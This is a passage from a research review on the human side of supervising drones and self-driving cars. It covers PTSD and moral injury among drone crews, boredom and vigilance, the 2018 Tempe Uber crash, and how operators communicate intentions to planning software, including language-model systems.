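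The researchers suggest that the difference may reflect accumulated burnout more than exposure to combat, and note that pressure in the Israeli job grows with seniority. The evidence is weak because only 12 of the 41 were newer operators, all the participants were volunteers from one base, and some may have feared that colleagues would recognise their answers. The researchers also compared many measures across five pairs of groups, so a few differences would likely appear by chance.

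### How many operators have PTSD?

Researchers have estimated how common PTSD is from anonymous questionnaires and medical records. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) reports another survey of Air Force crews. *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (Psychiatric News, 2013) describes a study of the records of 709 Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) uses the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 had served as drone operators.

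| Source | What counted as a case | Share of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2010 survey | Symptom score of at least 50 out of 85 | 5% |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2012 survey | Symptom score of at least 50 out of 85 | 1.6% |
| Chappelle and colleagues, web survey published in 2014 | Required pattern of symptoms, each at least moderate | 4.3% |
| Chappelle and colleagues, survey published in 2019 | Required pattern of symptoms, under newer criteria | 6.2% |
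| Wallace and Costello, on Air Force pilots' records | Diagnosis between 2003 and 2011 | Under 1% |
| Nelson and colleagues, Army records | Diagnosis between 2012 and 2014 | 3.3% |

The 1.6% and 4.3% figures appear to come from the same survey, since the two papers report the same response rate and almost identical participants. If so, the difference in definition alone nearly tripled the rate. Just under half of the crews responded, and in special operations units only 27% did. If PTSD was twice as common among those who did not respond, the true rate would be about 6.5% instead of 4.3%.

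Medical records probably miss cases. Wallace and Costello cite evidence that military personnel are two to four times as likely to report symptoms of a mental disorder in an anonymous survey as in a screening that identifies them. Pilots who report symptoms may have to stop flying. Low rates among pilots also may not hold for the rest of the crew. In Air Force records up to 2019, drone pilots had fewer mental health diagnoses than other airmen, but sensor operators and other non-pilot crew had about a third more new diagnoses of PTSD, after adjustment for age, deployments and other differences.

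Xue, Sun and colleagues write in their review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (August 2026) that Nelson's team found PTSD in 8.2% of Army drone operators within 24 months. That figure is not in the original paper, which reports 93 diagnoses among the 2,856 operators, or 3.3%, compared with 6.9% among other soldiers. The mistake may have come from the study of Air Force pilots' records, in which 8.2% of drone pilots had some recorded mental health problem. Those problems included difficulties with a partner that required only counselling, and just three of the pilots were diagnosed with PTSD.

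After adjusting for age, time since combat and other differences, Nelson and colleagues found that operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34% lower than other soldiers'. But they also adjusted for each soldier's latest score on a PTSD questionnaire. If drone work changes how many symptoms people develop, comparing soldiers with similar scores hides part of the effect. Operators were also 35% less likely to have taken the questionnaire, possibly because they seemed well or played down their symptoms to stay on duty.

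The review by Xue and colleagues is a useful guide to the debate but unreliable on prevalence. They say PTSD is about as common among drone operators as among certain combat troops, and sometimes more common, but the figure they cite for operators is lower than the one they give for deployed troops. They also attribute to Nelson's team a comparison of surveillance and strike crews that the team did not make. Finally, they report more burnout in strike crews than in surveillance crews, whereas the early Air Force study found the reverse.

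The review also argues, too strongly, that operators often can't qualify for a diagnosis of PTSD because nobody has threatened their lives. Under the DSM-5, the current American diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to disturbing details through a screen counts as trauma if it is part of a person's job.

The review cites a rate of 21.5% among combat-exposed military personnel in Ukraine for complex PTSD, a form with additional problems in relationships and self-image. It gives no separate rate for Ukrainian drone operators. Research on them would be especially valuable because many work within reach of enemy artillery and drones, so they are in danger themselves and also watch others die. The British study *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* reports that robust research on operators' well-being is scarce and mostly based on US personnel. Almost nothing in this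 literature concerns civilians such as rescue drone operators or robotaxi assistants.

### Does distance protect?

Some argue that drone crews should suffer less than other combatants because nobody is shooting at them, while others argue that they see more. A fighter pilot may leave within minutes of dropping a bomb, but a drone crew may follow a man through his daily routine, kill him and then examine the scene in high definition. *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, published by the advocacy group SOAA, quotes Yackley, a Reaper crew member who recalls sitting over a target for eight hours, "literally finger on the trigger".

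The PTSD figures provide some evidence that distance protects operators. Chappelle's team put the rate among personnel returning from deployment at 10 to 18%, well above any figure in the table. Such comparisons involve different questionnaires and different kinds of people, but under-reporting in the anonymous surveys would have to be severe to explain the whole gap.

The evidence that watching does harm is more specific. In the 2019 survey by Chappelle and colleagues, crew members who had experienced more events in which bystanders died were more likely to meet the symptom criteria for PTSD. The significant events included killings of civilians by enemy forces and cases in which crew members felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death. This supports the idea that crews are affected by what they see and their part in it, even from thousands of miles away. But a survey taken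 at one time can't establish the cause, because people with PTSD symptoms may remember more such events or blame themselves more for them.

Wallace and Costello describe a survey in which intelligence staff who watched combat footage reported more distress than colleagues in the same units who did other work. But the two groups had almost the same rates of PTSD symptoms, at 2.5% and 2% respectively. Close watching may therefore make people unhappy or exhausted much more often than it gives them PTSD.

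An interview study that Gal and colleagues summarise, however, found no current PTSD due to remote warfare among drone crews. It did find raised distress, but the distressed crew members did not consider remote warfare an important cause. They could be right, since long hours and night shifts would distress most people. But the effects of long hours are hard to separate from those of watching combat. In the web survey published in 2014, crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week, or had spent more than two years in their posting, were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. They were more tired, but had probably also watched more combat. Together, hours and length of posting explained only about 3% of the variation.

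"Distance" also combines several conditions that can occur separately. A Reaper crew in Nevada is physically safe, sees a great deal and may drive home to family an hour after a combat mission. Its members lack the companionship of a deployed unit, which Wallace and Costello describe as a protection against combat stress. Army operators often serve with the troops they support and may know the soldiers they see wounded, yet they had fewer diagnoses than other soldiers. This result can't show that working far from the battlefield protects people.

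Distance probably protects operators from some of the fear that contributes to PTSD in ground troops, but there is much less reason to think it protects them from exhaustion or guilt. Moral injury is the largest gap in the evidence. In 2017, Wallace and Costello found no relevant research on it among drone operators. The US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL, 2026) cleared slides on the subject for public release in June 2026. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the final draft of the annual US defence bill required a study of moral injury, burnout and post-traumatic stress among drone operators and analysts.

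### Would more autonomy help?

More autonomy could relieve the working conditions that crews complain about most. If software flies the aircraft and watches the empty roads, an air force can shorten shifts and let more people sleep at night. It could instead keep the shifts as they are and assign each crew more aircraft. Rebensky and colleagues found lower stress with more automation, but they studied a five-minute simulated search with no real lives at risk.

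Automation can also concentrate the worst parts of the job. In the earlier example, a Ukrainian bomber needs 25 minutes to reach its target and five to attack. A pilot who flies one bomber spends 25 quiet minutes before the attack, while a pilot who takes over five bombers in turn can carry out five attacks in that time. The second pilot watches less video per attack but does far more killing per hour. None of the operator surveys described above tested whether this is easier or harder to live with.

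If the machine also decides when to attack, the operator allows attacks rather than carrying them out. If a strike kills a child, she may feel under management by consent that she did it, and under management by exception that she failed to prevent it. Either can lead to moral injury. She might feel less guilty because the machine chose, especially if the interface makes the victims seem distant, but she might also feel more helpless. Xue and colleagues describe helplessness as a burden on surveillance crews who watch people suffer and can't intervene, although they don't show how common it is.

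A supervisor with no power to intervene could only watch what the machine did. One with a few seconds to intervene might be worse off, because she could spend years wondering whether she should have been quicker. This is plausible but untested. A study would have to follow crews who fly similar missions with different degrees of control, and record their hours, what they saw and whether they had a realistic chance to change the outcome. Those records might also help the operators. For example, a coastguard operator whose drone turned away from a swimmer could learn from the log that she had four seconds to stop it and needed ten to understand what was happening.

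## Motivation: boredom, engagement and effort

Most of a supervisor's shifts involve nothing distressing. A coastguard operator may watch empty sea for weeks between rescues. How well she watches during those weeks depends partly on her motivation, meaning whatever starts, directs and sustains her effort.

Motivation differs from ability, mood and intention. At three in the morning, an operator monitoring video of the sea may still be able to tell a hull from a whitecap, feel cheerful and intend to watch until six. Yet she may have stopped trying, and look at the screen without searching it. More training would not help, because she already has the skill.

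Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting something to occupy one's mind and not finding it in the task at hand. Vigilance is readiness to notice rare signals over a long period, and psychologists call its decline the vigilance decrement. A bored operator can stay vigilant, but she has to force herself. *Bored participants biased data* describes boredom as a signal that something needs to change, and reports that people who can't escape a boring task often find that concentrating takes more effort and tend to put speed ahead of accuracy.

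### Why reliable machines are dull to watch

Suppose a drone makes one serious error in 100 hours. The operator catches half of these errors if she watches casually and 90% if she watches carefully. Careful watching therefore catches 0.4 more errors per 100 hours, or one extra error every 250 hours (about 31 eight-hour shifts). If engineers make the drone ten times as reliable, catching one extra error takes more than 300 shifts. The effort may still be worthwhile, since one error could kill someone, but she sees no evidence of that on an ordinary shift.

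The operator also gets little feedback on her effort. A careful shift and a careless one usually end the same way, with the drone back on its pad and nobody hurt. Someone steering a boat sees the bow turn when she moves the wheel, but the operator of a drone that navigates itself sees the same picture whether or not she is paying attention.

### Depletion or withdrawal?

Psychologists explain failing vigilance in two main ways. In the resource theory of the American psychologist Joel Warm, watching for rare signals is hard work, and sustained watching depletes a limited mental resource. In theories of effort regulation, the operator could still do the task but puts less into it because it offers her too little in return. The two accounts lead to different expectations:

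| | If resources run out | If people withdraw effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that suffer most | Difficult ones | Dull or unrewarding ones |
| How the work feels | Demanding and increasingly distressing | Boring, with falling engagement |
| When the end is in sight | Performance stays low without rest | Performance can recover at once |
| Use of the machine's advice | No clear expectation | People accept more of it, to save effort |

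The psychologist Robert Hockey set out an influential version of the second account in 1997. In his model, a person compares her performance with a goal she has set. If she falls short, she can try harder, which keeps performance up but leaves her tense and tired and makes her neglect less urgent tasks. Or she can lower the goal. The coastguard operator might begin the night meaning to check every speck on the water, and by four o'clock settle for checking only objects the size of a boat.

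Hockey's model implies that an operator can score well while under strain. As long as she compensates by trying harder, she may miss no more targets than usual. The strain may show only in an unanswered radio call, or in how little energy she has left when an emergency begins.

Earlier experiments support both accounts. A 1995 meta-analysis of vigilance studies by Judi See, Warm and two colleagues found that people's ability to detect signals declined more on harder tasks, as resource theory implies. In 2005, Gunn, Warm and others found that people got worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated drone mission of about 32 minutes. Two years later, Parsons, Warm and others let people use a mouse to destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared. Depletion alone can't easily explain this improvement, because the extra action gave people more to do. Being able to act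 on what they found probably made watching more worthwhile.

The two accounts have also become more similar. According to *Task Related Effort*, recent researchers have turned from the idea of a draining resource towards the physiological and neural burden of sustained effort. If that burden grows the longer effort lasts, people may withdraw effort from difficult tasks first. A greater decline on hard tasks would then no longer distinguish the two accounts.

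### Two hours with four drones

Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested these ideas on 131 psychology undergraduates with an average age of about 20. The researchers used the same simulator as the earlier experiment with 101 students, but set it to about two tasks a minute instead of 6 to 14. Each student supervised four drones for two hours.

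The two main tasks were again counting symbols and authorising weapon releases, with software recommending answers for students to confirm or change. The weapon task was harder because students had to check whether the software had marked the right tanks as targets, and enemy tanks differed only slightly from friendly ones in size and gun length. The software was right 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% of the time for the other 64.

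Task engagement fell by a very large amount over the two hours, about 1.3 standard deviations. Distress did not rise, and students rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100. With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task stayed fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. With the better software, the decline was smaller and shorter. Accuracy declined less on the counting task. On both tasks, students left more items unopened after the first 45 minutes.

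Resource theory can explain why performance suffered more on the harder task, and why it suffered longest there when the software was unreliable. It is harder to reconcile with the low workload, the steady distress and the late start of the decline, since vigilance in laboratory tasks usually declines most in the first 20 to 30 minutes. The recovery at the end is the best evidence for withdrawal, because students improved without resting when they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Wohleber and colleagues combine the accounts, suggesting that resources drained slowly and that a burst of motivation made up for the shortage at the end.

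Neither account explains how students used the software's advice. The researchers expected tired students to accept more of it, because accepting is easiest. On the tank task they accepted less, even when the software was right 86.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that judging the advice was extra work, which tired students avoided by ignoring the software. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

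The changes over time should be interpreted with some caution because each student saw only seven to nine items of each kind per quarter-hour. Accuracy on the counting task dropped in both groups in the second and fourth quarter-hours, which looks more like the effect of a run of difficult pictures than of fatigue. A run of easy items at the end could have exaggerated the recovery.

Engagement predicted whether students did a task better than it predicted how well they did it. The more engaged students left fewer counting items unopened in the second hour, but they were no more accurate on the tank task. Personality questionnaires did not predict performance at all, so this study gives an employer no reason to select operators by personality. (It did not measure hardiness or grit.)

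### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied a much duller job in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. A master's thesis from the same MIT laboratory, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully. The figures below come from the thesis unless stated otherwise.

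The 30 people who provided usable data were 23 years old on average, and 43% of the original 39 volunteers had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, searching for targets, tracking them and destroying hostile ones. The vehicles needed almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. Software prompted the operator to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Three people sat in the room at a time, each running a separate mission, with snacks, phones, books and a spare screen connected to the internet. They received $125 each, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

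The mission required about 1.9% of each person's time, or four and a half minutes in four hours, but people spent 11.4% of their time, or about 27 minutes, working in the interface. All three groups worked roughly this much, however often the software prompted them, because they revised plans and ordered searches that nobody had requested. They seem to have minded waiting more than working, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bored people simply save effort.

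Busier people found targets and destroyed hostile ones sooner, but they answered questions about the mission less accurately. Each additional percentage point of busy time was also associated with a drop of about 0.64 percentage points in the time that vehicles tracked their targets, apparently because the interventions interrupted software that tracked well by itself. The motivated intervention that Wang and Kosowski credit with raising performance therefore helped with some tasks here and hindered others.

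Researchers classified every moment of the video recordings. On average, people gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the time and watched it while doing something else for 22%. For the remaining 44% they were distracted, most often by reading, homework, email or their phones. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

The winner concentrated on the screen for 75% of the session. The runner-up was distracted for 37% of the session but scored almost as well (0.28 against 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 8, where lower is better). He argued about politics with another participant for about two hours, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Cummings and colleagues concluded from such cases that operators can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

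The evidence in the thesis doesn't support MIT News's stronger claim that operators were less bored and performed better "with a little distraction". Participants who paid full attention more of the time tended to perform better, although the correlation (0.37) fell slightly short of the usual threshold for significance. Five of the 30 destroyed neither of the two hostile targets. The researchers also noticed the runner-up's habit only after they knew his score. The woman he was arguing with looked at her laptop whenever he turned to his screen, but she was not among the top eight.

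Hart also concluded that performance need not fall at low workload, contrary to the inverted U. The thesis offers some support, since many people did well. But the three groups were equally busy in practice, so the experiment could not compare workloads as planned.

The runner-up's strategy suited this particular mission. He checked 42 times an hour, or about once every 86 seconds. If he spaced the checks evenly, he would see a new event 43 seconds after it occurred, on average. That delay was acceptable because targets were an hour apart and the vehicles moved slowly.

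### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. An operator sat in the driver's seat, so the vehicle was not unmanned, but her job was supervisory control. She had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

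NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an interior camera:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and does not predict that she will cross the car's path | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
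| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, relying on the operator instead. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the collision.

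The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the impact, but its records showed no interaction.

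She was distracted for about the same share of the time as the runner-up in the MIT experiment, and she switched back far more often. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. But at 44 miles per hour, a car covers more than 300 feet in five seconds. The runner-up lost a few seconds of searching because of the same habit, while she had about one second left to prevent a death.

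Investigators attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency and did not examine whether she was bored, but her job had many of the features that weaken motivation. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB also found that supervisors rarely reviewed the interior videos, so she had little reason to expect anyone to notice whether she was watching. She had recently received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars in autumn 2017, partly so it could run more of them. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators.

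Depletion is a poor explanation for this case. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, and the show began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the operator had not worn herself out by monitoring. She may have learned on earlier trips that monitoring rarely mattered, or she may just have wanted to follow the show. One case is not enough to tell which. Even if a perfectly rational operator sometimes looks elsewhere, that does not excuse a glance of 26.5 seconds at city speeds.

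Other operators also used phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber mostly checked the videos after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number may have been higher.

### Which remedies work?

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each test car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Rotation gives operators rest and variety, but two hours is a long time given that accuracy in the drone simulation began to fall after 45 minutes. A limit on hours would not have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened 39 minutes after the car entered public roads. A second operator might have prevented it by watching the road or objecting to the driver's phone use. Nobody can judge the new rules from Uber's later record alone, because the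 company also rewrote the software and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour.

Uber also installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to her supervisor. The best available test of alerts used a cruder system, which chimed on a preset schedule whether or not the operator was watching. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine MIT students complete two four-hour sessions, one of them with these chimes, in the same simulator as the earlier boredom study.

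The chimes did not significantly change performance or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some students found the alerts confusing when they were already working. The most distracted student paid attention when the chimes sounded. He scored lower with chimes than without, but the session with chimes was his first. He also scored above the group's average in that session and below it in the other. Mkrtchyan and colleagues take this as a sign that alerts can help distracted people, which is plausible but based on one student.

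These nine students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier study. They were less prone to boredom than the average American, and they received $400 for two sessions, while the earlier participants received $125 for one. Either difference might explain the gap. Within the group, however, proneness to boredom did not predict performance, and the best and worst performers were equally prone to it.

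Added tasks help most when they make the operator look at what the machine might get wrong. If the coastguard operator has to mark every vessel she sees and compare her marks with the drone's, she is searching the picture. Filling in fuel forms may keep her more awake, but it directs her attention to the forms. That can still help if an alarm will sound when she needs to stop, but it won't help her notice an error that triggers no alarm. Routine work doesn't guarantee engagement either. The students in the two-hour simulation had to deal with eight kinds of event, most of which needed a response, and their engagement still collapsed.

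Feedback could address the problem more directly by making careful watching visible. A supervisor could review a short random sample of video from each shift, or a trainer could insert practice targets and tell the operator afterwards which ones she found. The evidence for this is indirect. Students improved when they could see the end approaching, and people stayed vigilant when detecting something led to an action, so effort evidently depends on what people expect from it. The feedback has to be accurate, since scripted criticism lowered engagement in the experiment on stress described earlier. With practice targets, an operator may also mistake a real swimmer for a test and respond too slowly.

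Giving a bored operator more vehicles could keep her busier and also saves money, but it may lead to more errors. In *Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control*, people made more errors monitoring two drones than one. Hart compared the four-hour missions with busier ten-minute ones and found both the best and the worst performances in the long, quiet missions. These two studies differed in length, speed and number of targets, so they can't show that a busier operator would have done better. Extra vehicles may also leave the operator just as bored for most of the night, since their problems tend to come all at once.

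When an operator has only seconds to respond, designers can do more for safety by relying less on her motivation. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, trying 20 variations of Herzberg's path and assuming perfect sensors. Without any action from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

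## Intention: what the operator wants and what the machine does

An alert, calm and well-motivated operator can still get a result she did not want. For example, a mountain-rescue operator might tell her drone's planning software to "search the valley". She means "find the missing hiker before dark", but the planner maximises the area covered.

The valley has 8 square kilometres of open meadow and 2 of wooded gullies beside a trail. In the two hours before dark, the drone can cover all the meadow or all the gullies, because it has to fly slowly among trees. The operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the hiker is in the gullies. If the drone spots anyone it passes over, the two plans compare like this:

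| Plan | Share of valley covered | Chance of finding the hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Search the meadow | 80% | 30% |
| Search the gullies | 20% | 70% |

The planner sends the drone to the meadow. It has solved its problem correctly, but it was the wrong problem.

### Intention and its neighbours

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a commitment to a goal or plan. Once the operator intends to find the hiker before dark, she doesn't keep reconsidering whether to do it. She works out how, and she refuses to lend the drone to a survey team that afternoon because that would conflict with her plan.

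A wish involves no such commitment. The operator can wish both to find the hiker and to go home at four, but she can't sensibly intend both if she knows the search will last until six. A prediction is a belief about what will happen. She may predict that the drone will frighten some sheep without intending it, and she can intend to find the hiker while thinking she will probably fail.

An instruction is what the operator tells the machine to do, and it may express her intention badly. The drone can follow the instruction "search the valley" exactly and still not find the missing hiker. Her intention to rely on the planner, described earlier as a step between trust and reliance, is only a means to finding the hiker, so she should drop it if the planner stops helping.

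### Why plans surprise operators

The US Navy met this problem in a programme to develop planning software for unmanned vehicles. Experienced operators sometimes questioned the plans it produced. They had trouble specifying a mission in the form the software required and understanding why it chose a particular plan. Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, explained the conflict by distinguishing three kinds of goal:

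| Goal | Who or what pursues it | Navy example | Hiker example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Operator and planner | Identify threats in a region | Search the valley |
| Implicit | Operator only | Don't alert the enemy | Find the hiker before dark |
| Pre-programmed | Planner only | Use little fuel | Cover as much ground as possible |

The operator judges progress by the explicit and implicit goals, while the planner uses the explicit and pre-programmed ones. After an hour over the meadow, the drone has covered 40% of the valley, so the search is going well by the planner's measure. But the drone had only a 15% chance of finding the hiker in that hour, and half the daylight is gone. The longer the planner optimises, the more the two assessments can differ. Sometimes the implicit and pre-programmed goals agree, which may hide the problem until a mission in which they differ.

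Designers usually ask experts what they want to see and put that on the display. Linegang's team argued that this could make the conflict worse, because experts ask for information about their own goals and the planner's goals stay hidden. They proposed showing both sets of goals. Their prototype for naval surveillance drew a blue line where an enemy might detect the vehicle and a red line where the vehicle might be lost. Late in a mission, an operator might be willing to cross the blue line, while the planner treated both lines as equally forbidden. With both lines on the map, she could see why the planner was taking a detour and relax the limit that caused it.

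The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for the display is thin. Linegang and colleagues showed their designs to groups of experts but did not run a controlled experiment. Some groups praised features that others criticised, and experts who knew the planning software were generally more positive. The researchers interpreted the disagreement using their own model, which predicted that operators would dislike information about pre-programmed goals. Criticism of the display can therefore count as support for the model, which makes the model hard to refute.

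### Commands

An operator can convey an intention most directly by giving a command. Commands are quick, and operators need little training if the vocabulary is small. Barnes and colleagues describe a 2014 test in which commercial speech software generally recognised 70 to 80% of commands to small robots. Accuracy fell to 5% when the software's vocabulary was much larger than the robots needed, probably because more words sounded alike. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

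Better recognition doesn't solve the problem of meaning, though. Barnes's team give the example of "go to the bank", where "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution. The rescue operator's command is harder to repair because none of its words are ambiguous, and the planner interprets them all correctly but lacks the reason for the order.

She could add "start with the gullies" and "finish by six". But if the drone then finds a fresh footprint in the meadow, she has to issue another command. A command tells the drone what she wants done in the situation she had in mind when she gave it, and somebody has to notice when that situation has changed.

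### Delegating with a playbook

A supervisor can instead delegate, which means setting out what she wants and leaving some of the decisions to the machine. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five ways to do this. Applied to the missing hiker, they look like this:

| Method | What the operator specifies | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Find the hiker before dark" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
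| Plan | "Fly up the trail, then search both gullies" | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Prohibition | "Don't fly over the campsite" | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Stipulation | "Include the old hut" | Include it, or report that it can't |
| Policy | "The gullies matter more than the meadow" | Choose the options that score best under these priorities |

The difference between the first two rows matters when circumstances change. If a witness reports seeing the hiker in the meadow, a machine given the goal should change its route, while one given only the plan should carry on to the gullies. Operators can combine the methods, for example by giving a goal and two prohibitions.

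Miller's best-known design is the playbook, named after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. In one prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft, the operator chose a "play" such as "airfield denial", then had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She could add more detail, such as whether the aircraft should approach in formation, or press "Finish Plan" and let the software fill in the rest. A complete plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections. If the plan was impossible, for instance because the target was beyond the aircraft's range, the software reported the problem. This prototype handled plans and stipulations but not yet goals or prohibitions.

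*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments with a simple playbook. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, hand-set waypoints or both. The flexible interface improved performance. But the game hardly tests whether a machine can serve a purpose the operator has not stated, because everyone in it knows what counts as winning.

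Playbooks fail when purposes are left unstated. Miller (2014) points out in *Trust and Delegation* that an American football captain who calls a passing play doesn't have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents, because they share a background of rules and priorities, which he calls the "backplane". Machines have only the parts of it that designers have built in, such as a rule to return to a set point when the control link fails.

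Suppose the rescue drone has a play called "valley search", written for finding crashed aircraft. It never searches the same place twice, which makes sense for wreckage, but a lost hiker may walk into a gully an hour after the drone has cleared it. The operator assumes that any search for a person allows for this and isn't told that this play doesn't. Miller recommends that software warn the operator before starting a play that will run down the fuel reserve. The same approach could work here if the display showed that the play was designed for a stationary target, but designers can only display assumptions they know they have made.

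### Combining a language model with formal rules

A language model can supply some of this missing background, because it has learned from a great deal of text about how people do things. But it can also propose steps in an impossible order or assign a robot a task it can't perform. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, tried to get the flexibility without the errors. Their system combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. A typical rule has this form:

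always (if a casualty is detected, then eventually a rescue follows)

The system doesn't turn the operator's speech into such rules. Experts wrote them beforehand from emergency plans for a chemical plant, including the rule that rescues come before other tasks. During a mission, it works as follows:

1. Software labels what the robots' cameras see as a task, such as a fire, or a resource, such as a water source. The operator can correct the labels.
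2. The rules determine which orders of tasks are allowed, and the software assigns tasks to groups of robots.
3. The language model retrieves a similar case from a library of plans and proposes several ways to carry out each task. The operator can question or revise them by voice or text.
4. An optimiser chooses among the proposals and assigns each step to a robot. The operator can drag tasks from one robot to another.
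5. Software checks throughout the mission that the robots can still satisfy the rules.

In simulated missions, the system completed 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. Eighteen volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists, then planned missions both by hand and with the system. Non-specialists' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48 with the system, and plan quality rose from 7.9 to 9.0. The abstract reports a 49% drop in physiological stress, but the body of the paper gives that figure for workload ratings on a questionnaire. Stress measured by sensors fell by about 11%.

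Human checking was still essential. When the researchers removed it, plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. In one case the software mistook green smoke for a useful resource, and an expert relabelled it as a toxic gas fire. In an 11-minute demonstration with 40 robots, one operator performed 140 actions in the interface, about one every five seconds, although the paper describes the operator's involvement as sparse.

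These results are better evidence that the system makes good plans than that it understands intentions. Chen and colleagues measured quality by how closely a plan matched an answer prepared by experts. A volunteer who wanted something else but accepted the system's proposal would still have scored well. Non-specialists also revised proposals less often than experts (0.3 times on average, against 1.1), which the researchers attribute to unfamiliarity with the subject. People who can't tell whether a plan matches their purpose may accept it anyway.

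The formal guarantee is similarly limited because it covers only what the experts wrote down. A drone that finds the hiker at midnight still satisfies the requirement "eventually a rescue follows". The designer would have to add the deadline, and no rule can guarantee that the drone will meet it.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

A machine might also infer what the operator wants from her actions. Barnes's team describe a simulated robot that estimated its human partner's preferences and updated the estimate after each decision the partner made.

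The calculation can be quite simple. Suppose the rescue planner starts with a 60% probability that the operator wants the whole valley covered and a 40% probability that she cares most about the trail. She then drags the camera back to the trail. If operators do this 10% of the time when they want full coverage and 60% of the time when they care about the trail, the probability that she cares about the trail rises to:

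(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 80%

The planner could now send the drone to the gullies without her instruction, but she may have moved the camera to check on a rescue party walking up the trail. The designer didn't include that possibility, so the planner would still calculate 80%. Inaction is even harder to interpret. As with the missed countdown described earlier, the operator may have left the route unchanged only because she was busy. A planner that always treats inaction as approval will learn the wrong preferences.

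Inference would be most valuable when the human and the machine can't communicate, as when an uncrewed escort loses its link to a fighter pilot. Researchers asked seven Swedish specialists, including four fighter pilots, about this situation in an imagined reconnaissance mission around 2040. Four of the seven would let the escort continue as long as it kept to its search plan. Two would want it to abandon the mission and land or crash in a designated area, to protect people on the ground. One was prepared to destroy it to protect the information it carried.

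The seven interviewees considered the same event in the same mission but gave different priorities to safety, secrecy and completing the task. Seven interviews can't show how common each view is, but they do show that an escort could understand the situation perfectly and still misjudge its pilot's intention. The pilot therefore needs to settle these priorities with the escort before take-off. A clear plan also helps the pilot, who can follow the escort on radar and treat any departure from its route as a sign that something has changed.

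### Feeling in control

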